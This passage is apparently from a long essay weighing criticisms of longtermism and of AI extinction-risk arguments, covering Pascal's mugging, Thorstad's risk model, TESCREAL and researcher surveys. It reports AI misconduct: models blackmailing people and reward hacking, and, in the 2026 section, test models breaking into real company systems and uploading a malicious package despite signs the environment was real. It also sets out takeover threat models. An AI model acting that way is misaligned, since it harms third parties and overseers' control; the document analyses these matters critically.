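Greaves and MacAskill use a smaller future of 10¹⁴ lives, for which the same cut is worth a million lives. Ten billion people at a time would reach that total in about a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts, without space colonies or simulated minds. A critic who dismisses the calculation as science fiction therefore hasn't answered it. Bostrom's largest version is easier to attack. As Torres quotes it, a one per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives makes a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". Multiplying those figures gives a result a trillion times bigger. If an error of that size makes no difference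 to the conclusion, the conclusion hardly depends on the estimates.

Torres illustrates the smaller figure with a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will one day exist by a millionth of a percentage point. Torres writes that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to choose. Torres then turns to climate change, which Ord gives a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with one in ten for AI. If existential risk is what counts, warming that kills a great many people but leaves civilisation able to recover ranks low.

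Critics call longtermism a licence to neglect the living, and some longtermists have made that charge easier to make with their own words. Bostrom called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" and warned against spending on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) quotes the columnist Christine Emba, who found the idea "compelling at first blush" but its practical implications "worrisome".

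Defenders answer, as they did to Hossenfelder, that ranking causes isn't indifference. That is fair, but it defends ordinary charity better than it defends strong longtermism. If reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, the poor will have to wait until nobody can find a way to reduce it further. The weaker longtermism of MacAskill's book avoids this, because it makes the far future one priority among others and doesn't oblige anyone to act on every such calculation. The movement has behaved more like the weaker view, with about two-thirds of its money still going to other causes in 2022.

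Torres also alleges that longtermism can justify sacrificing people, not just neglecting them. In Bostrom's example, Torres writes, the right thing is "obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings". This doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. Most people accept side constraints, moral rules that forbid certain means, such as killing the innocent, even for a better result. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument that we ought to do what is best for the far future to cases where doing so violates no serious constraint. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists accept constraints but points out that Bostrom would keep pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options.

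Defenders of longtermism tend not to mention that many philosophers who believe in moral constraints think enough lives can override them, so that it might be right to kill one person to save a million. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, they far exceed any such threshold. A longtermist who wants the constraint to hold must therefore treat it as absolute or explain why unborn lives don't count towards the threshold.

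Singer worries more about longtermism's followers than its authors. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warned that viewing current problems in terms of extinction can "shrink those problems to almost nothing, while justifying almost anything" that helps us survive. Later in the column, also published in The Kathmandu Post as *The hinge of history* (2021), Singer recalls that the Nazis thought the Reich they promised justified extermination and enslavement. Singer doesn't suggest that any living longtermist would condone atrocities, but adds that Marx never imagined a regime ruling by terror in his name. The comparison shows that people can abuse a doctrine that promises an immense future. It doesn't show how likely that is in this case, and one could say the same of many political movements that Singer's readers admire.

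In the *Aeon* essay, Torres traced longtermism to transhumanism, the wish to use technology to take people beyond their present biology, and to total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of wellbeing in them. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, which mainly answers that essay, grants that Torres sometimes points to important issues. It objects that longtermists disagree among themselves far more than Torres allows, and that neither doctrine is essential to longtermism. In *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, kbog (2020) had already argued, in discussing Bostrom, that the view requires only a future that is potentially very valuable compared with the present. But kbog conceded that "some sort of value aggregation is required", meaning that the value of different lives must still be added up.

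The exchange then turned personal. *A harmful idea*, a rejoinder, suggests that the defender Avital Balwit would have lost her chances of a grant or a post at Bostrom's institute if she had agreed with the criticism. That may be true, and it is a reason to check her quotations, which anyone can do, but it doesn't answer her arguments. Torres's break with former colleagues likewise doesn't answer the *Aeon* essay.

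### Lives that may never begin

Singer's remark that Hossenfelder quoted, about lives that have not begun and may never begin, concerns the premise that Bostrom's sum depends on most. The philosopher Jan Narveson put the opposing view in a slogan: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On that view, extinction would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ who never lived would have lost nothing, so almost all of Bostrom's figure disappears.

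Longtermists reply with a comparison from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who influenced most of them. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end human history.

Neutrality about adding people to the world also leads to a contradiction if "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good." Imagine that a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better one. Both lives would be exactly as good as no child, and so as good as each other, but one is plainly better for the child. A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that existing and not existing are hard to compare, rather than equal, but then it is unclear how to weigh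 extinction at all. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a life of pure misery, so defenders also need to explain why bad lives count when good ones don't.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a 2023 essay for *Radical Philosophy*, Crary takes no side on whether creating more happy people is a moral gain. She thinks the question is incoherent when asked in the abstract, and that philosophers who puzzle over it should reject it rather than try to answer it.

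Someone who doubts that unborn lives count, but doesn't rule it out, still has to face the argument. If they give the idea a ten per cent chance of being right, Bostrom's cut in risk is still worth ten million lives in expectation. If they give it one chance in a million, the cut is worth a hundred. The original number is so large that almost any amount of doubt still leaves many expected lives, and many people take this as a sign that the method has gone wrong.

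### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky, who belongs to the circle that suspicion threatens, named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You think there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is true. The stranger then raises the offer to ten million times what your wallet is worth, which makes your expected return ten times what you would hand over. However low you set the probability, the stranger can offer a prize large enough to offset it. Thorn's "Super Hitler" was an example of Pascal's mugging.

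One response is to argue that the more a stranger promises, the less likely the promise is to be true, so the probability falls as fast as the prize grows. Another is to ignore any probability below some limit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a problem with the second. Suppose you hold a ticket that is certain to win a good prize, and somebody offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 per cent chance of a prize many times better. You would probably accept. After ten thousand such swaps, each reasonable by itself, you have about one chance in 22,000 of winning something unimaginably good. To avoid that outcome, you must at some point refuse a slightly less likely prize, no matter how much better it is. Both choices are hard to accept, so fanaticism, the philosophical term for the willingness to follow tiny probabilities of vast rewards, is a problem for everyone's theory of decisions, not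 only for longtermists'.

The 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's example can describe one person's share of a large collective effort, so it doesn't by itself make AI risk research a Pascal's mugging. If a million people together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the average share of each is a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Voters are in much the same position, and voting isn't usually considered a Pascal's mugging. The test is whether the danger is reasonably likely and the whole effort has a reasonable chance of working against it.

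Whether an action helps or harms is a bigger worry than the size of its estimated effect. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-hundred-million change in risk, and an action meant to lower a risk may raise it. Yudkowsky, for example, helped launch one of the leading AI companies while warning about what such companies might build. If a small reduction in risk counts as saving a hundred million lives, an equal increase counts as losing them, so the calculation doesn't help a donor who can't tell which one a donation will bring about.

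Singer advises choosing measures that would be worthwhile anyway. He said in Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019) that too much of the movement's money was going to "rather speculative long-termism" and that a focus on AI takeover would make for "a very narrow movement". In the 2021 column he argued that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as almost anything else to improve the far future, and does good in any case. Prindle Institute (2022) answers fanaticism with the same idea, that people with better values, living in more just societies, may respond better to whatever crisis comes.

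This idea is attractive, but Singer asserts it more than he argues for it. Schooling may well be good preparation for the problems of 2080, but if there is a serious chance that AI kills everybody in the next fifteen years, children starting school today won't be able to do much about it.

### Thorstad's reply from within expected value

David Thorstad, a co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, objects to longtermism while conceding nearly everything that Singer and Torres dispute. He grants that unborn lives count in full, accepts expected-value reasoning, and allows that the risk of extinction may be high. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) argues that the value of reducing that risk may still be modest.

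Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of surviving two (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At Ord's estimate of one in six, that comes to five centuries' worth, which is a long way from a billion years.

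Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving the risk in later centuries the same, raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus the unchanged expected value of later centuries, or v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

The r cancels out, so removing this century's risk entirely adds v, the value of one century, whether the risk was one in two or one in a million. A high risk makes our efforts more likely to matter, but it also means that the civilisation we save probably won't last long, and in this model the two effects offset each other exactly. Thorstad's point is that if the danger persists, the enormous future that longtermists hope to protect is unlikely. This weakens the case for putting existential risk first, although people who think the world is terribly dangerous usually take the danger as a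 reason to do so.

Growth changes the result less than one might expect. If each century is worth v more than the one before, the gain becomes fv/r, which is six times as large at Ord's figure for r. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the risk stays constant forever.

Most longtermists reject it because they think we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If the risk drops from r this century to a much smaller s in every later century, survival is worth v/s, and the same action adds frv/s. The table shows the value of Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk under several assumptions. The three middle rows assume ten billion lives per century.

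| Assumption | Value of the cut, in lives |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 100,000,000 |
| Risk of 1 in 6 this century, then 1 in 10,000 per century | 1,000,000 |
| Risk of 1 in 6 for twenty centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | about 32,000 |
| Risk of 1 in 6 in every century | 600 |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count | 80 |

Defenders therefore have to show that the risk will fall soon and very far, not just that it will fall one day. Colonies on other planets would protect us from an asteroid but would do little against a hostile superintelligence, and there is no obvious reason to expect new technologies to stop creating new dangers. AI itself is a more promising source of such a drop. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shares our aims would remove most natural risks and reduce many man-made ones, and Tallinn has said that if we get AI right the other risks become "much more manageable".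 That would supply the sudden, lasting drop the argument needs, but the astronomical value of preventing extinction would then depend on a prediction about what a machine nobody has built would do for us.

Parfit thought that if humanity acted wisely in the next few centuries, it would get through its most dangerous and decisive period. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we are not living at the most important time in history. This doesn't refute the idea that we live in a "time of perils", because a century can be unusually dangerous without being the most important one. But it does mean that longtermism's best-known advocate doubts a claim that critics often treat as part of longtermism.

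The last row of the table matters most for AI. Counting only people alive now lowers the value of the cut in extinction risk from a hundred million lives to 80 lives. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for about $5,000, so the cut would be a better use of money than those charities at any price under $400,000. At the same rate, reducing extinction risk by a full percentage point would be worth 80 million lives, or $400 billion spent on malaria. Alexander, Shulman and Thornley make this case for AI risk research without relying on longtermism. Neither the objections to counting unborn lives nor Thorstad's model affects it. It does depend on the danger being real and on some work reducing it, and nobody has measured how much risk a given sum of money removes.

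### Crary's objection to counting

Singer would keep measuring and comparing wellbeing but drop the emphasis on extinction. Crary thinks this method would still be a bad guide. She argues that effective altruists assume a detached observer can measure wellbeing anywhere from what she calls the "point of view of the universe", and so can compare the wellbeing of someone who needs a malaria net, a caged hen and a person living ten thousand years from now. In her view, an injustice such as racial violence is more than a quantity of suffering, and recognising it requires knowing its history and the institutions that perpetuate it. The detached observer sets these aside, so she thinks people who rely on the method will overlook the causes of misery and draw money away from the movements that fight them.

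Effective altruists have replied that they can also assess social movements or use the methods of sociology. Crary says this reply fails because the flaw is in their viewpoint, not in what they choose to measure. Her claim implies that nobody who compares outcomes impartially can understand an injustice, yet economists and historians seem able to do both.

Her evidence from MacAskill's and Ord's books is more persuasive. On climate change, she finds, they discuss clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but barely consider that society may have to change. MacAskill admires young activists mainly because they increase support for climate pledges. She is also appalled by the "chillingly casual" way he guesses that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. These passages show what two writers found natural to discuss, which matters because donors give so much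 money on their advice, but they don't prove that the method made them write that way.

Crary also doesn't say how a person with a hundred pounds to give should choose between a campaign for justice and bed nets. She might answer that this is the wrong question, or at least that no formula can settle it, but the person still has to decide where the money goes.

### The charge of descent from eugenics

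Gebru and Torres went further in an April 2024 paper in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday* that Burrell and Metcalf (2024) edited. The paper's acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (a 1990s version of transhumanism), Singularitarianism (whose followers look forward to runaway machine intelligence), Cosmism (which includes the hope of spreading through space), Rationalism (the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings), effective altruism and longtermism.

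DAIR, Gebru's research institute, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in that movement as a result. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres reached this view by reading leading figures' writings, using investigative reporting to trace funding, and drawing on histories of eugenics. They distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children, from a second in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation.

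The link between longtermism and eugenics is partly real. Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1950, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley wrote of humanity "consciously fulfilling its real destiny", and Ord writes of "rising to our full potential" by becoming something beyond present humanity. But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true or what people now use it for. Galton, who founded eugenics, also invented the statistical measure of correlation, which researchers use to study racial discrimination.

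Living authors' own writing is better evidence, and some of it is bad. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, also by Torres, reproduces an email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996, at age 23. In it, he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When Bostrom learned that Torres had found the email, he published an apology in which he called the slur repulsive but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote. The apology doesn't establish that, though Bostrom could easily have ruled it out. Torres also quotes a leaked email in which Scott Alexander called the idea of genetic differences in intelligence between groups "probably partially correct".

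Other quotations are weaker evidence in context. Torres cites *Existential Risks*, in which Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures" among the possible dangers and imagines a species that becomes more fertile and less clever. Bostrom then largely dismisses the danger, saying that IQ scores have risen over the past century and that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other changes overtake it. Elsewhere he wrote that racism is unacceptable, and the transhumanist FAQ, most of which he wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics. Yudkowsky's ten-part plan for a eugenics programme was, as Torres says, "a fictional exercise".

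Torres and Crary both draw on Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving a life there may do more for the long-run future and, other things being equal, is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. Torres takes this to mean that we should care more about the rich. Beckstead says in the same passage that the lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards, and his argument rests on economic differences, not genetic ones. In practice, other things are far from equal, because saving a life costs much less in a poor country. But Beckstead's conclusion does follow if we value a life partly by its effects on the distant future, and readers who find it repugnant have a real objection to valuing lives that way.

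Much of the rest is guilt by association. MacAskill asked the podcaster Sam Harris for an endorsement, and several longtermists went on Harris's programme after he had defended Charles Murray, who argues that genes explain part of the gap in IQ scores between races. A participant in Bostrom's mailing list wanted to separate the races, though others there objected. Torres sees the same pattern in Singer's view that parents and doctors may end the lives of some severely disabled infants, yet Torres and Crary find Singer's warnings about longtermism useful. Torres acknowledges that not every longtermist holds these views and objects to how far influential longtermists tolerate them. That narrower complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether future lives count.

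Crary's own charge of racism does not rely on leaked emails. She argues that the climate crisis already harms racialised and Indigenous people most, and that treating it as less urgent because humanity will survive it is callous towards them in particular. A longtermist could answer that an engineered plague or a hostile AI would kill those people too. That is a good answer if such dangers are real, and it again rests on the interests of people now alive.

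Ozy Brennan criticizes the bundle itself in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan agrees that the concept can help confused outsiders, who can easily come across Yudkowsky or Andreessen without knowing anything about transhumanism, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may well fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. *Asterisk* shares a funder with much of the movement, but the point is easy to check against Jaiswal's summary, which lists Moskovitz, who funds AI safety research, alongside Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Torres says that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true, but they would give a government opposite advice about whether to slow AI down.

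Gebru and Torres also concede that many people who work on artificial general intelligence don't hold these beliefs, but maintain that the beliefs drive the race to build it. Evidence of shared donors and old mailing lists isn't enough to establish this. They would need to show that the companies would have acted differently without the ideology, and the prospect of enormous profits seems enough to explain much of what the companies do.

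The paper's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on eugenics. Gebru and Torres say in the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do any task. Many of the researchers they criticise would agree, since those researchers warn about such systems in large part because they fear we couldn't tell in time whether one was safe. Gebru and Torres want companies to build systems with a defined purpose instead, and many people who fear extinction would be relieved if companies did.

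## The scientific objection that AI extinction is speculation and a distraction

Funding AI risk research for the sake of people now alive makes sense only if the danger is real, and many science communicators say it isn't. They claim that there is no evidence AI could cause a catastrophe, that the people who warn of one lack the relevant expertise, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true without the others, since people without the relevant expertise might still be right and a real danger might still get too much attention.

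### Carl Brown's case against the science channels

Carl Brown, who has worked in software since the 1980s, runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. In his late 2025 video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he accuses SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill, three popular science channels, of presenting AI as an "inevitable" god-like force that will save or destroy humanity. He groups the mistakes he sees under lethality, inevitability and exceptionalism. Another of his videos is only about SciShow's "We've Lost Control of AI", which Hank Green presented and the campaign group ControlAI sponsored.

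Brown calls the idea of extinction by AI "unsupported nonsense". He argues partly that adding more computers to today's methods won't produce artificial general intelligence, citing the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus is a long-standing sceptic, but Sutskever runs a company that aims to build superintelligence. When he said that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, he meant that the way to build more capable AI was changing. Many researchers did share Brown's doubt about scaling. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the field's main American association, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

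That question is still open, but AI has improved a lot since Brown's video. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the figure at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, mostly for software tasks. Brown also disputed OpenAI's claims about its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies had systems with perfect scores by July 2026. One viewer thought Brown was "dead set" on AI making no progress in the near future, and anyone who came to expect that from his videos was wrong within a year.

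Brown is right that people can stop or regulate the development of AI, and a video that leaves its audience thinking otherwise does them a disservice. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on that development being inevitable. One of the videos he criticises is titled "Superintelligent A.I. Will Be Unstoppable", which could mean only that nobody could stop such a machine once it existed. ControlAI's lobbying for binding limits would be pointless if nobody could prevent such a machine from being built.

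Under exceptionalism, Brown attacks the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. According to his sources, physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, the project began in June 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Researchers have worked on neural networks, which today's AI is based on, since the middle of the last century, so by this count the bomb came much faster. One viewer, who didn't like the comparison either, thought Brown had shown only that he disapproved of it. How fast AI has developed depends on the starting date chosen. The design behind today's chatbots dates from 2017, and progress since then looks fast by almost any standard. In any case, a technology that develops slowly can still kill people, though governments have longer to prepare for it.

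Brown's best complaints are about what SciShow left out. Green quoted the 2023 statement on extinction but not a longer call for "red lines" on AI from 2025, which also names disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Hinton signed both, while other Nobel laureates, including the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Daron Acemoglu, signed only the 2025 call. Viewers would have learned more from hearing about both. But the red-lines call also warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and become increasingly hard to control, so its signatories are poor support for the view that such fears are nonsense.

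He also points out that the testers had disabled Claude's safeguards in an Anthropic bioweapons test that Green described. Viewers should know this, but testers disable safeguards deliberately, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Green quoted an essay in which Amodei says that people don't understand how AI works, a claim Brown had tried to refute in an earlier video. One viewer compared AI models to the weather, which is hard to predict although we know the physics. Another replied that engineers know what each part of a model does but can't trace how the parts together produce a particular answer. Both were right, but the weather comparison is not very reassuring. People who worry about AI want to know what it will do, and knowing the physics of air doesn't tell anyone where a storm will be in three weeks.

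corbin, a forum user who recommended the video as "a straightforward dismantling of AI fearmongering", remarked that Brown was too busy hunting for whoever had paid the channels to supply any good sneers. Payment is a reason to check what a video leaves out, but Brown still has to show that its claims are false. He has solid evidence for the harms he would rather discuss, including lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Nobody could have evidence of that kind for human extinction, since there would be no one left to sue.

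### Bender and Hanna on agents and responsibility

Emily Bender, a linguist, wrote the disputed paper on large language models with Gebru and others, and the sociologist Alex Hanna directs research at Gebru's institute. They present a podcast about exaggerated claims for AI. In the May 2026 episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they played clips from a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, and criticized them with a guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal.

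Some of the clips deserved criticism. In one, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Sanders that anyone who wonders what smarter machines would do to us should go to the zoo and see which species is in the cages. He said he had done this "experiment" with his three-year-old son. Maréchal objected that it wasn't an experiment, and Hanna questioned whether greater intelligence makes one creature dominate another. Bender added that viruses and bacteria can wipe us out too. Bender's point is a fair answer to Tegmark, but it also means that something can be deadly without being intelligent. Maréchal was less fair to Sanders when she said he believes AI will become conscious. In the opening clip, he says that people could lose control of AI that is smarter than they are, which doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

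Their main objection is that such talk excuses the people in charge. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, said the danger comes from agents, which companies design to act for long periods without supervision. Bender called these "synthetic text extruding machines" that somebody has connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna said Krueger had shifted attention away from the people who decide which critical systems to connect agents to. Maréchal said that nuclear weapons, the usual comparison, exist and have exploded, and that nobody thinks a bomb makes decisions.

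They are right that companies and officials should be responsible for what they connect. But a company can be entirely responsible for a machine it can't control, just as a zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger. The word "random" is also wrong. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, which a system acting at random couldn't do.

Maréchal also said that machines can't fully do anything she does all day, such as mentoring people or negotiating, and this claim has held up better. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. That weakens the claim that AI can already replace whole professions. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because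 a system that is bad at mentoring may be very good at breaking into computers.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A more detailed attack on the evidence came from people who want AI to advance quickly. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In November 2025, they published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They begin by noting that critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

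Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't give an AI the aims its makers intend. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and we ended up liking ice cream. They think a model trained to be helpful will likewise acquire strange preferences, and once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The Mechanize founders reply that evolution is a bad comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like upbringing. For example, someone who grows up where everybody thinks charging interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

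This is a good reason to doubt the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, but not to be confident that they will match. Training, like upbringing, rewards the behaviour that somebody can see, and people raised on strict rules often learn to break them discreetly.

The founders also object that no evidence seems to count against the theory. When a chatbot is kind, Yudkowsky and Soares say its makers trained it to sound kind, so its kindness proves little about what it wants. By that standard, the founders write, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody. They find this reasoning closer to theology than to science. But we trust the colleague largely because other people's minds are built like ours and we have known many people. We have far less to go on with AI. That may justify Yudkowsky and Soares's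 suspicion, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty in their title.

The book does cite some real behaviour, such as models blackmailing people or cheating on programming tasks, but the founders reply that this behaviour looks human rather than alien. A reader on the EA Forum thought this reply missed the point, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Another reader argued that some failures may not appear until systems are very capable, so logical arguments about them should be considered before they can be tested.

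Their disagreement about time matters most for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares believe we get only one try, because an AI strong enough to defeat us will do so the first time our methods fail. The founders expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist some kinds of control but can't take over, just as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They think engineers would notice and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is plausible, but it depends on problems being visible and small enough for us to survive, and on companies stopping to fix them while rivals continue.

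The founders accept that AI poses some risks. They think the most likely are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Their essay is therefore a much stronger argument against Yudkowsky's certainty than against the ordinary case for AI risk research, which requires only perhaps a few per cent chance of catastrophe.

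### What happened in 2026

Most of these criticisms date from before the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Testers had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three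 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Harm from an AI acting outside its makers' intentions is no longer purely hypothetical. But the incidents were far less serious than extinction, and they don't show that models have alien desires. A model that keeps hacking because hacking is its task looks more like the reward hacking that the Mechanize founders already worried about. Bender and Hanna could fairly add that people set the exercise and left the connection open. A believer in gradual improvement could say that the companies caught the problem while it was still small. Someone who fears a catastrophe could reply that the models continued despite evidence that they were attacking real targets, and that a configuration mistake would be more dangerous with a much more capable system that had the same habit.

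Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that the incidents and new warnings from researchers also pushed the "once-abstract" risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

### Who counts as an expert

Ten days after Martin's article, the drone writer Faine Greenwood published *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), a long and very rude essay about the people giving these warnings. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the United States had handled consumer drones the way it has handled AI. In this scenario, aviation safety experts "in sensible khaki pants" would have lost their jobs, and the money would have gone to recent graduates and bloggers who study the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. While real drones kept hitting passenger jets, these researchers would call people technically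 illiterate for asking how the dogs would get thumbs.

The joke works because nobody is trying to breed such a dog, whereas several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build machines that can outthink people. Greenwood's remarks about shared houses and orgies in the San Francisco Bay Area may be relevant to whether safety researchers are independent of the companies, but not to whether the researchers know their subject.

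If belief in the danger were confined to that social circle, AI researchers in general should reject it. Maréchal thinks they do, and said on the podcast that there is an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the idea is "cuckoo". Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the leading conferences. Among other things, she asks them how likely it is that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

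*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives results from the 2024 wave, which had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The larger 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), had 2,778 respondents. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to the question above was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Still, 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as humans were more likely than bad ones.

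Critics often suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. Only 15 per cent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid respondents, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction, yet they gave the same median estimate, 5 per cent.

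Answers were very different in a self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard were asked a similar question before it began, their average answer was 50.5 per cent.

Some bias could remain, but it would have to be very large to make the worry rare. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance would fall by about half, from 38–51 per cent to roughly 17–26 per cent. Christiano is not neutral, but anyone can check his arithmetic. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic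 researcher's human extinction warning*. Even if every researcher who didn't reply had given less than 10 per cent, about 6 to 8 per cent of all those contacted would still have given that much or more.

The answers are much less reliable as forecasts. In 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date they gave for an even chance that every occupation could be automated was 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction question. The survey is good evidence that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously, but it gives little support for 5 per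 cent or any other specific estimate of the risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London tried to avoid the framing problem by asking researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, and no single worry dominated. The sample of 4,260 people was larger than Grace's, but the response rate was lower. The reported rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, and the final sample is about 4 per cent of those invited.

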